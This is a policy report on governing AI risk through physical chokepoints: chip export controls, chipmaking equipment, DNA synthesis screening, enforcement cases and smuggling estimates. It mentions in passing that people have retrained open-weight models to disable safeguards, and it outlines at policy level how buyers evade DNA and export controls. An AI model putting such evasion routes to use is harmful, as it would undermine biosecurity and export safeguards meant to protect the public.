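# Regulating chips, laboratories and infrastructure instead of AI models: the options and their limits

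## Where AI and AI-assisted harm depend on physical things

Governments that want to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) can write rules for AI models, such as which tests a developer must run, which requests a chatbot must refuse and who may use it. They can instead regulate the physical things that AI and AI-assisted harm depend on. An AI company needs chips, buildings and electricity. A person who wants to use a chatbot's advice to start an epidemic needs biological material and somewhere to work on it, and a person who wants to black out a city needs access to the equipment that runs the grid. Export controls on chips, checks on orders for synthetic DNA and security standards for power companies all take this approach.

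### Training, running and copying a model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which determine the model's output for any input. During training, software feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most computationally demanding stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People usually call this computing power "compute" and measure it in operations (single arithmetic steps) or in chips.

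Running a copy of a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes much less computing power than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which argues for regulating compute, estimated that a single copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips. Inference still takes up most AI compute because models serve millions of users, even though each answer uses little. A single running copy is extremely difficult for a regulator to find, whereas training a leading model is hard to hide because of its industrial scale.

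Many developers keep their models' weights on machines they own or rent and let customers send in requests over the internet. These developers can watch for abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Open release has benefits, including private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies. But the developer can no longer monitor or control downloaded copies, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, and anyone who has a copy can train it further. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes numerous open-weight models that people had retrained specifically to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

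### From chipmaking machine to trained model

The supply chain for a leading AI model starts with a machine that uses extreme-ultraviolet light to print extremely fine patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines commercially, and it has said it has never shipped one to China, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival would need a long time to catch up.

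The machines go to foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, traces who makes each part. TSMC fabricates the logic, which does the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds it data, and TSMC then packages logic and memory together. The four leading US designers of AI chips took roughly 80 to 85% of TSMC's supply of this packaging even after that supply had expanded, but only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and personal computers use those wafers too. Restricting packaging or memory would therefore affect little besides AI, while restricting advanced logic would also affect many ordinary products.

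Most finished chips go to data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's designs make up most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Model developers often use chips that another company owns. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A regulator can therefore question a second company about a training run, and that company has its own records of which customers rented its chips.

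What comes out at the far end is a file. Everything before it has weight, a price and a delivery address.

### From a model's advice to a target

A second chain runs from information to physical harm. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a policy guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the route to a biological attack into two phases. The first, planning and design, covers the idea, the search for information and sometimes the design of a modified organism. A chatbot can help with this phase, though much of what it offers is already in journals, manuals and online videos. The second, physical execution, is the only phase in which anyone can fall ill, and it covers obtaining materials and equipment, working with them, and releasing the agent.

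Biosecurity researchers call the step between the two phases the digital-to-physical transition. A digital genetic sequence becomes a physical molecule, usually because a company has made the DNA to order and posted it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats this step as the natural place for a safeguard, since it is the same however the customer arrived at the sequence. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) adds other places where the transition can happen, including benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory, and laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

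One large trial offers evidence on how much the physical phase holds people back. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work and randomly gave some of them access to the language models of mid-2025. The models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, although the novices who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. This account comes from *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide published by the US think tank IFP. It was written by staff of Sentinel Bio, one of the trial's funders, who would bet that this is the last null result of its kind. The finding fits the view that bench work was the harder part for beginners, but the models tested are now well over a year old. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* similarly concludes that physical bottlenecks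 in general "still matter, but they are weakening".

An attacker may need only an ordinary computer to attack a power grid or a waterworks. The attacker turns advice into software and uses it against the target's operational technology, the computers and controllers that run pumps, turbines and switches. In that case there is no unusual shipment to intercept, and the only physical point left to defend is the target itself.

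| Link | Where a regulator could act |
|---|---|
| Chipmaking machine | Export licence: government permission to send a listed item to a given destination, user or use |
| Foundry | Duty to check who is ordering a chip and what it can do |
| Chip | Export licence, register of owners, technical check on the chip's location |
| Data centre | Reports of very large computing jobs, checks on the customers who rent |
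| Trained model and its advice | Tests, refusals, limits on release (rules on the model itself) |
| Biological material | Screening of DNA orders and customers, permits for dangerous pathogens |
| Laboratory equipment | Buyer checks, licences for sensitive machines, records of resale |
| Target | Disease surveillance and cleaner indoor air, protection of operational technology |

Several rows rely on know-your-customer checks, in which a seller must establish who the buyer is and whether the purchase has a legitimate purpose. Batalis warns that these checks can be slow and costly, and that a seller may not recognise the name of a new company or a small foreign institute.

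### The proposal

The case for physical controls is that objects are easier to restrict than files. Once a file is public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, a method of encryption, as a warning about trying to contain an algorithm. A chip, by contrast, can do only so much work, and while one person uses that capacity nobody else can. Someone also has to make, sell and ship machines, chips and DNA, and at each step a government can ask who the buyer is, keep a record or stop the sale. Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes synthetic DNA as the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". The proposal is to regulate such points instead of the model, which appeals to some people because it would leave models open to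 everyone.

A 2023 commentary for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney had already observed that most governments were aiming their rules at the creation or use of AI, and suggested compute as another target for regulation. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had told its author that cloud companies could screen their customers and the computations those customers ran. The commentary also pointed to DNA synthesis as a possible parallel, but noted that no other industry was as concentrated as semiconductors.

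### Four questions to ask of any control

Plenty of physical things play some part in AI or in an attack, and most of them would make poor places for a rule. Sastry and colleagues argue for compute on the ground that leading models depend on it and that it is detectable, excludable (an owner can keep others from using it), quantifiable and made by few suppliers. IFP's authors argue for DNA on the ground that nearly every route needs it, that few companies make it well and that an order reveals something about the buyer's purpose. Put together, the two arguments yield four tests:

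1. Is the input necessary, or can people reach the same end without it?
2. Are its suppliers few enough for a government to supervise?
3. Can authorities see its movement from seller to buyer and afterwards?
4. Can they tell harmful use from ordinary use?

An input that passes the first two tests is a chokepoint, meaning that an activity cannot easily do without it and few enough suppliers control it that someone could monitor or cut off access.

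Pipettes, the hand tools that laboratories use to measure and move small amounts of liquid, would be a poor target for regulation. IFP and its partners spent several months assessing more than 200 places to intervene in the biological chain, "from pipettes to biosafety cabinets", and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Pipettes partly pass the first test, because laboratory work requires some way of handling small volumes, but they fail the others. They are sold so widely that no one could track them. Batalis notes an active second-hand trade in laboratory equipment on auction sites, as well as suppliers who cater to schools and hobbyists. Hospitals and terrorists could also use the same pipettes, so a licence requirement would fall almost entirely on harmless people.

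Leading AI chips are a much better target for regulation. Training a frontier model requires large numbers of them or close substitutes, though some narrow systems with dangerous abilities need far fewer. Very few companies supply them. Their movement is visible in bulk, because a cluster of tens of thousands of chips draws tens of megawatts and fills a building that needs permits and cooling. By January 2026, the world's stock of AI chips required over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. However, a single chip is small and easy to move, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a determined owner might put even a large data centre underground.

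Chips do badly on the fourth test because training a model for drug discovery and training one for cyberattacks look much alike from outside. A satellite photograph of a data centre cannot show which is happening, or whether the machines are doing AI work at all. To find out, a regulator would need the data centre's owner to monitor its customers' work, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy. Chip controls therefore rely on proxies for harmful use, such as the buyer's country or the amount of compute. A DNA order gives better evidence because the seller can read what the customer wants made.

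### How controls work and how people respond

A control can work by denial, which blocks an acquisition, by deterrence, which discourages the attempt, or by detection, which leaves a record that exposes the buyer, perhaps after the sale. Critics tend to judge a control only by whether it blocks acquisitions, which IFP considers a mistake. It cites LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that American car owners began to fit in the 1980s and 1990s so that police could trace stolen vehicles. LoJack did not stop a thief from driving off, but car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2% of cars carried one, because thieves could not tell which cars had it.

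The comparison with car theft is weaker for someone planning a single catastrophe. A professional car thief steals repeatedly, and each theft adds to the chance of taking a car with a transmitter. The attacker may need to succeed only once, and may care less about being arrested afterwards. Detection also has to come early. A record that leads police to a suspect during weeks of laboratory work can prevent an attack, but if they find it after a release, it helps only with the prosecution.

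One way people adapt to a control is substitution, which means replacing the controlled input with an uncontrolled one. IFP gives the standard broth for growing bacteria as an example of something it would be futile to control, since hobbyists routinely mix their own. Sastry and colleagues worried that gaming chips, which US export rules did not restrict, would become powerful enough to do some of the work of restricted chips. A country can also substitute by building its own industry. Sastry and colleagues report fears that export controls were speeding up China's efforts to do this, and the reply that China had begun those efforts long before the controls.

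Diversion means moving a legally sold item to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid. The original sale may look faultless, so the remedy has to come afterwards, through inspections, resale records or location tracking. Relocation means moving the activity, rather than the item, to a country without the rule or to a supplier who does not apply it. Tests of DNA companies have shown that a determined buyer could obtain hazardous sequences from firms that screened badly or not at all, which is why IFP puts wider coverage ahead of better screening software.

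Buyers can stockpile goods between the first rumour of a rule and the day it takes effect. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US controls blocked such sales. These stocks eventually run out, but until then the control restricts buyers less than its text suggests.

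The last common response is to split purchases so that each stays under a threshold. Any rule that starts at a certain number of chips or a certain length of DNA gives buyers a reason to do this. When the purchases go to different sellers, each seller may see only a harmless fragment. Sellers would have to pool their records to solve this, because better software at one company cannot reveal what a customer bought from others. Early work on a shared clearinghouse for this purpose has begun in the DNA industry.

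## Controls on chipmaking machines and chip factories

A country that cannot buy enough AI chips may try to make them, which requires machines that only a few companies know how to build. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of these machines to China. Chinese factories still make limited numbers of AI chips. They use foreign equipment that they bought before the rules tightened or that the rules still allow, along with some Chinese tools.

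### Why so few companies can make an advanced chip

A chip factory builds circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, one layer at a time. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material beneath, lay down thin films or fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of these steps, and a fault in any of them can ruin it. Engineers call the share of working chips the yield, and even a factory with good machines may need years of trial and error to raise it.

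Lithography is the hardest step to replace. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines that make most advanced Chinese chips use 193-nanometre light. The best DUV machines are immersion models, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A factory without EUV can expose the same layer several times on an immersion machine to get finer lines, but each extra exposure takes time and adds chances for error. ASML relies on specialised suppliers, including the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf.

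Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply many of the other tools. A newcomer that bought from all of them still could not match TSMC, because much of TSMC's advantage is knowing how to run the machines together at a high yield. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips and connecting them vertically, also owe much of their advantage to this kind of knowledge.

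### Licences for machines, parts and servicing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, BIS tightened its chip rules every year from October 2022 to December 2024, then left the machine controls largely unchanged into 2026. US companies need licences to sell China advanced tools for etching, deposition, testing and measurement, and they may not service such tools in Chinese factories that make advanced chips.

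The allied rules are looser. The Netherlands forbids ASML to export EUV machines to China (TrendForce, *USMCA Enters Annual Review*), but it requires a licence for immersion DUV machines only for the more advanced models (van Gerven, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, 2026). In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, complained to the US Secretary of State that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China that autumn (Bloomberg Government, *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns*, 2026).

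ASML and Tokyo Electron can also still service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, including models they can no longer sell there. The machines need constant maintenance, so both companies keep full-time staff at customers' sites to calibrate tools and swap parts. Some experts think China's restricted machines would all stop working within a year without that help. ChinaTalk's analyst doubts this, because most of the engineers who do this work in China are Chinese and could continue it for a new employer. Parts would be harder to replace than staff. For example, a DUV machine uses up its laser light sources, and it is unclear whether a Chinese supplier could replace them all.

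### The Entity List and goods made abroad

The Entity List restricts sales according to who is buying, whereas licence rules for a type of machine depend on what the machine can do. Once BIS has put a company on the list, a seller usually needs a licence to send that company anything subject to US export rules, however ordinary. Coastal PVA Technology, a small Californian firm, paid more than $1.5 million in 2026 for selling brushes used in chipmaking to branches of SMIC, China's leading foundry. A senior executive told BIS that the firm had not known such sales were illegal, according to Kharon (2026), a company that researches sanctions risks.

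US law also applies to some goods that never enter the United States. It usually covers a foreign-made product if more than 25% of the product's value comes from controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule can also cover a product with no American parts, if its maker used American technology or software or if major equipment in the factory was made using such technology. Applied Materials has claimed that its technology is in every chip factory in the world, which suggests how widely the rule could apply.

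In June 2026, BIS fined the German engineering company Bosch about $36 million because two of its German subsidiaries had made sensors and automotive software for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in plants that relied on equipment derived from American technology. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS found that Bosch's US compliance team was too small and lacked the expertise to handle the rule when it came in. If a company of Bosch's size can miss the rule, smaller exporters outside the United States probably miss it more often.

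### Chips made for hidden customers

A foundry may not know who will end up with the chips it makes. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC had made the chip for another Chinese chip designer, which it has since stopped supplying. US officials later estimated that Huawei had more than two million of these chips.

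Under the foundry due diligence rule it issued in January 2025, BIS presumes that any logic chip made with a process of about 16 nanometres or finer is a restricted AI chip until someone shows otherwise. (The figure names a generation of technology and no longer measures any part of the chip.) A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the chip's designer. Alternatively, the foundry or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a leading AI processor. Attestations from packaging companies are useful because a designer can order several modest pieces of silicon and have them joined into one powerful chip.

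The rule also added reporting duties and a know-your-customer form. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for unapproved designers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These measures put the burden of proof on a few large companies with a lot to lose, which is a sensible use of a chokepoint. They do little about SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei inside China.

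Customers can also evade controls on chip design software by hiding their identity. In July 2025 the US company Cadence Design Systems pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and faced combined penalties of $140 million. BIS said that Cadence had reason to know one of its Chinese customers was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List.

### Sales to SMIC and the $252 million settlement

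Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion, and most of them needed no licence. In September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials that it would need licences for many further sales to SMIC, and that December BIS added SMIC and several subsidiaries to the Entity List. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes what Applied Materials did next.

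Applied Materials applied for licences but also continued shipping without them. It moved the final assembly and testing of its ion implanters, the machines that fire charged atoms into silicon, from Massachusetts to South Korea, and its Korean subsidiary then sent them to SMIC. The company's trade staff believed that the work in Korea turned the machines into foreign goods outside US control. They had borrowed this test from customs law, and it is not in the export regulations. BIS concluded that the machines remained American because production had begun in Massachusetts and nearly all the parts had come from there. It counted 54 shipments and two attempted ones, worth about $126 million in total.

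In February 2026 Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay about $252 million. BIS said this was twice the value of the goods and the most the law allowed. The company must also complete two audits, and faces a three-year ban on exporting if it fails to pay or to finish them. Freifeld and Ward reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own investigations.

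Even the maximum fine equalled only about three months of the business at stake, since Applied Materials thought that losing SMIC as a customer would cost it more than $1 billion a year. The fine also came more than three and a half years after the last shipment, when SMIC already had the machines. However, the order contains some evidence that controls on machines can hurt chipmakers. SMIC's leaders had pressed for quick delivery because a shortage of implanters was delaying a subsidiary's expansion.

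Internal messages at Applied Materials show why a control is weak when only one country applies it. In January 2021, an executive warned that several competitors were telling SMIC "that they can deliver now". The company knew that foreign rivals could quickly supply most of what it sold to SMIC, and it expected never to win back any orders it lost.

### Affiliates, parts and stockpiles

While Applied Materials was breaking the rules on some shipments, it was also supplying SMIC affiliates that BIS had not listed, and BIS did not charge it over those sales. Traditionally the Entity List has covered only the companies and addresses named on it, so a listed company's subsidiary could keep buying under its own name. In September 2025 BIS published an Affiliates Rule to extend the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule less than two months later,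 during trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027.

Ownership may also be getting harder to check. Exporters could once insist that Chinese distributors name the final users of their goods. Beijing has since told Chinese businesses to ignore certain US sanctions, and a trade lawyer interviewed by Kharon expects fewer distributors to cooperate.

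A restricted machine may contain parts that the rules do not cover. SMIC, for example, could not safely run its ion implanters without an outer enclosure and a loading system, both of which were made in Asia and fell outside US jurisdiction. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for closing gaps in the controls on components of chipmaking equipment. ChinaTalk describes a widespread trade in unauthorised spare parts, some based on leaked designs, which makes small components much harder to supervise than a whole lithography machine.

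Early buying was another gap in the controls. China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales in early 2024, when Chinese factories were stockpiling equipment. By the second quarter of 2026, China's share was 14%, according to TrendForce (2026). Samsung's memory shipments of December 2024 were also a stockpile, but each stack of memory can be used in only one processor. A lithography machine can keep producing for many years if someone maintains it, so restricting servicing is one of the few ways left to affect machines that China already has.

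### What Chinese factories can make

China's output of AI chips is growing but still small by world standards. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, examined a US decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best. Researchers estimated that the policy would allow sales of just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. This implies Chinese production of less than about half a million. The world's stock at the start of the year was equivalent to about 15 million of Nvidia's H100, which has similar processing power to the H200.

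Factory capacity seems to be a large part of the problem. Fifteen AI chip companies are competing for SMIC's advanced production lines, and Huawei has taken 43% of the capacity for 2026 and its rival Cambricon 11%, according to *华为43%，寒武11%*, an article in the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体. Low yields have made the shortage worse. The Financial Times reported early in 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's AI processors worked when they came off the line, double the share a year earlier but still less than half.

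The chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. In *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, Hart (2026) puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60 to 70% of the H100's performance when running language models. In the low-precision arithmetic that newer AI systems use, it delivers about a seventh of the output of Nvidia's much more recent B300. Huawei says a new processor, the Ascend 960DT, will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

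Strong revenue at Chinese chipmakers is weak evidence of progress in AI chips. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, in the state-run Global Times. But SMIC also makes large numbers of simpler chips. The memory maker CXMT took in $17.8 billion, about seven times as much as a year earlier, according to Zhang (2026), *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, but a worldwide memory shortage has pushed up its prices. CXMT's latest products are a type of memory used mainly in phones and laptops (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). The high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips is considerably harder to make.

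Market share is also misleading. The Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that could come true even if China remains short of computing power. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so Chinese suppliers would gain share even if their output did not grow.

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and in short supply. Chinese lithography machines are well behind. Press reports in December 2025 described a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that could generate the right light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely.

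### Do the controls slow China down or speed it up?

快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports that ASML argues a tougher ban would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese equipment. ASML has an obvious commercial interest, but the argument is plausible. A foundry that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to risk its production on an unproven Chinese one. If it loses that option, Chinese toolmakers gain a guaranteed customer and a working factory where they can find and fix faults in their machines.

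Relaxing the controls does not seem to reduce China's determination to become self-sufficient, which is a problem for ASML's side. Tang and Tran found no sign that H200 sales were changing Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. They cite reports that the Chinese government approved some imports only on the condition that buyers also bought Chinese chips. Industry observers quoted in the Global Times called the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. The Global Times is state media and has an incentive to portray the controls as futile, but if the observers are right, selling China more machines would increase its chip output without making it less eager to replace those machines with its own.

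Whether a ban is worthwhile probably depends on the machine. A ban on etching tools gains little time, because Chinese substitutes are nearly good enough, and it gives Chinese toolmakers a larger market. Lithography is a better target. ChinaTalk's analyst thinks that if ASML's machines in China stopped working, advanced chipmaking there might not recover for some years. That delay matters most to people who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive, while those who expect a contest lasting decades may think it isn't worth strengthening China's tool industry.

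These controls would also hurt other countries. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that cutting off ASML's equipment or servicing would reduce output at CXMT and YMTC, another Chinese memory maker, and raise prices for servers and consumer devices during a shortage. It adds that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has before.

### The MATCH Act and the dispute with allies

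Congress is considering a bill to make allied controls as strict as American ones. Members introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. An early draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), required US officials to seek countrywide allied controls on key machines and a policy of refusing exports and servicing to certain Chinese factories. If allies did not adopt these restrictions within 150 days, the United States would impose them itself through the foreign direct product rule. The bill would also write existing controls into law, so that a president could not trade them away in negotiations with China.

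Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that allies and US technology companies got some of the bill's restrictions removed, but the bill kept a countrywide limit on immersion DUV machines. Negotiators also softened the section on servicing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China, instead of facing an outright ban.

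On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on finished chips to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of passing, but as of December 5 neither chamber had held a final vote.

The proposed controls could be very costly for ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. JPMorgan estimates that the controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

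The Dutch government says it must decide its own export controls. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch government at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that European controls already worked, with no leakage, and that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed.

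Allied governments have resisted American export controls before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk's analyst expects less resistance this time because the United States has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years, and both countries already tolerate some use of the foreign direct product rule against smuggling. But the United States would struggle to use its strongest penalty, cutting ASML off from American technology, because TSMC needs ASML's machines to make American companies' AI chips.

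## Licensing, counting and locating AI chips

China can also buy finished AI chips, either with US permission or through smugglers. Unlike a lithography machine, a chip fits in a hand, needs little maintenance and can pass through several owners, so BIS has to worry about resales as well as the sale it licensed.

### From first sale to scrap

An exporter first classifies the chip by finding the entry on the US control list that describes it. For AI chips and the servers that contain them, the right entry depends mainly on processing power. The classification, the destination and the buyer determine whether the sale needs an export licence. If it does, BIS can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions.

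BIS relies largely on exporters to screen buyers and report suspicious ones, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). But exporters often see only part of the supply chain. Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to companies that build them into servers, and a server may then pass through several distributors before it reaches its user. The law also gives exporters little reason to look further. They commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to use its power to fine companies that did not know about a violation.

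BIS or the exporter may inspect the customer's site after delivery. An inspection takes a lot of staff time and shows only where the chips were that day. Smugglers have also sometimes fooled inspectors by staging the site.

US rules still apply when an owner resells a chip, so a foreign company that sends a restricted chip on to China needs a US licence just as the original exporter would. However, BIS can do little to enforce this against a reseller with no business in the United States. Owners also have no general duty to report that a chip has failed or been scrapped, so a broken chip and a smuggled one can look the same in the records.

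### How the rules measure a chip

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Nvidia's H100 can carry out about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so its score at that bit length is about the same. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of them.

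In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for chips sold to China if they had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition mattered because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic power of its A100 and H100 but had slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to develop its language models V3 and R1. Grunewald and Fist estimate that these chips were only 10 to 30% less powerful than the versions on sale elsewhere.

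In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and added a test of performance density (TPP divided by chip area), so that buyers could not get around the limit by using many small, efficient chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,370, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density.

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | US policy on sales to China |
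|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 5,000 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 5,000 | Free of the AI chip rules until October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,800 | Free of the AI chip rules until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,370 | Free of the AI chip rules until April 2025, available again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | Licences considered case by case since January 2026 |
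| B200 | about 2,250 | 36,000 | Still barred |

The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's TPP, which makes it a poor chip for training. But TPP does not measure memory, and the H20 reads data from its memory faster than the H100 does. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a company runs a finished model. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

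Chip designers know how far they can go under any fixed threshold. BIS can lower it, but a lower threshold covers more ordinary products, and companies that have already imported chips of the previous design can keep them. Judging each sale separately avoids this problem but gives officials more discretion and companies more reason to lobby them.

### From refusal to case-by-case licensing

The United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 chip in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of it. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, saw a wider shift in White House policy towards protecting American firms' market share, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

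In January 2026 BIS went further and agreed to consider licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000, subject to a limit on memory speed. It had previously presumed it would refuse licences for chips this powerful. The new limit covers the H200 but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. China could therefore apply to buy chips with more than three times the TPP that triggered the controls in 2022.

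In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was restarting production of H200s for Chinese customers (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence, according to Faisal, although it still earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

Congress may now take some decisions about chip exports away from the administration. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the measures lawmakers plan to attach to the annual defence bill, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

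### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody has directly counted the AI chips smuggled into China. In 2023 Grunewald and Fist thought there was an even chance that more than 12,500 would be smuggled in during 2024. By June 2025 they had raised their central estimate for 2024 to about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Part of Grunewald and Fist's model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found about 70 sellers advertising restricted Nvidia chips online, and Grunewald and Fist's own search of three Chinese marketplaces suggested a similar number. Reports of sales per seller varied much more, so the model uses a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. With 70 sellers, that gives between about 14,000 and 840,000 chips a year. The model also includes a second kind of smuggling, in which cloud companies outside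 China buy chips in bulk and send some of them to China.

Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026. It put the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers worked from both ends of the trade:

- **Diversion:** They added up the chips in criminal cases and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced the figure for allegations that might be wrong and chips that might never have reached China, then raised it for smuggling that nobody had discovered. This gave about 530,000.
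- **Resale:** They estimated how many sellers operated in China and how much each sold, using much the same method as Grunewald and Fist. This gave about 700,000.

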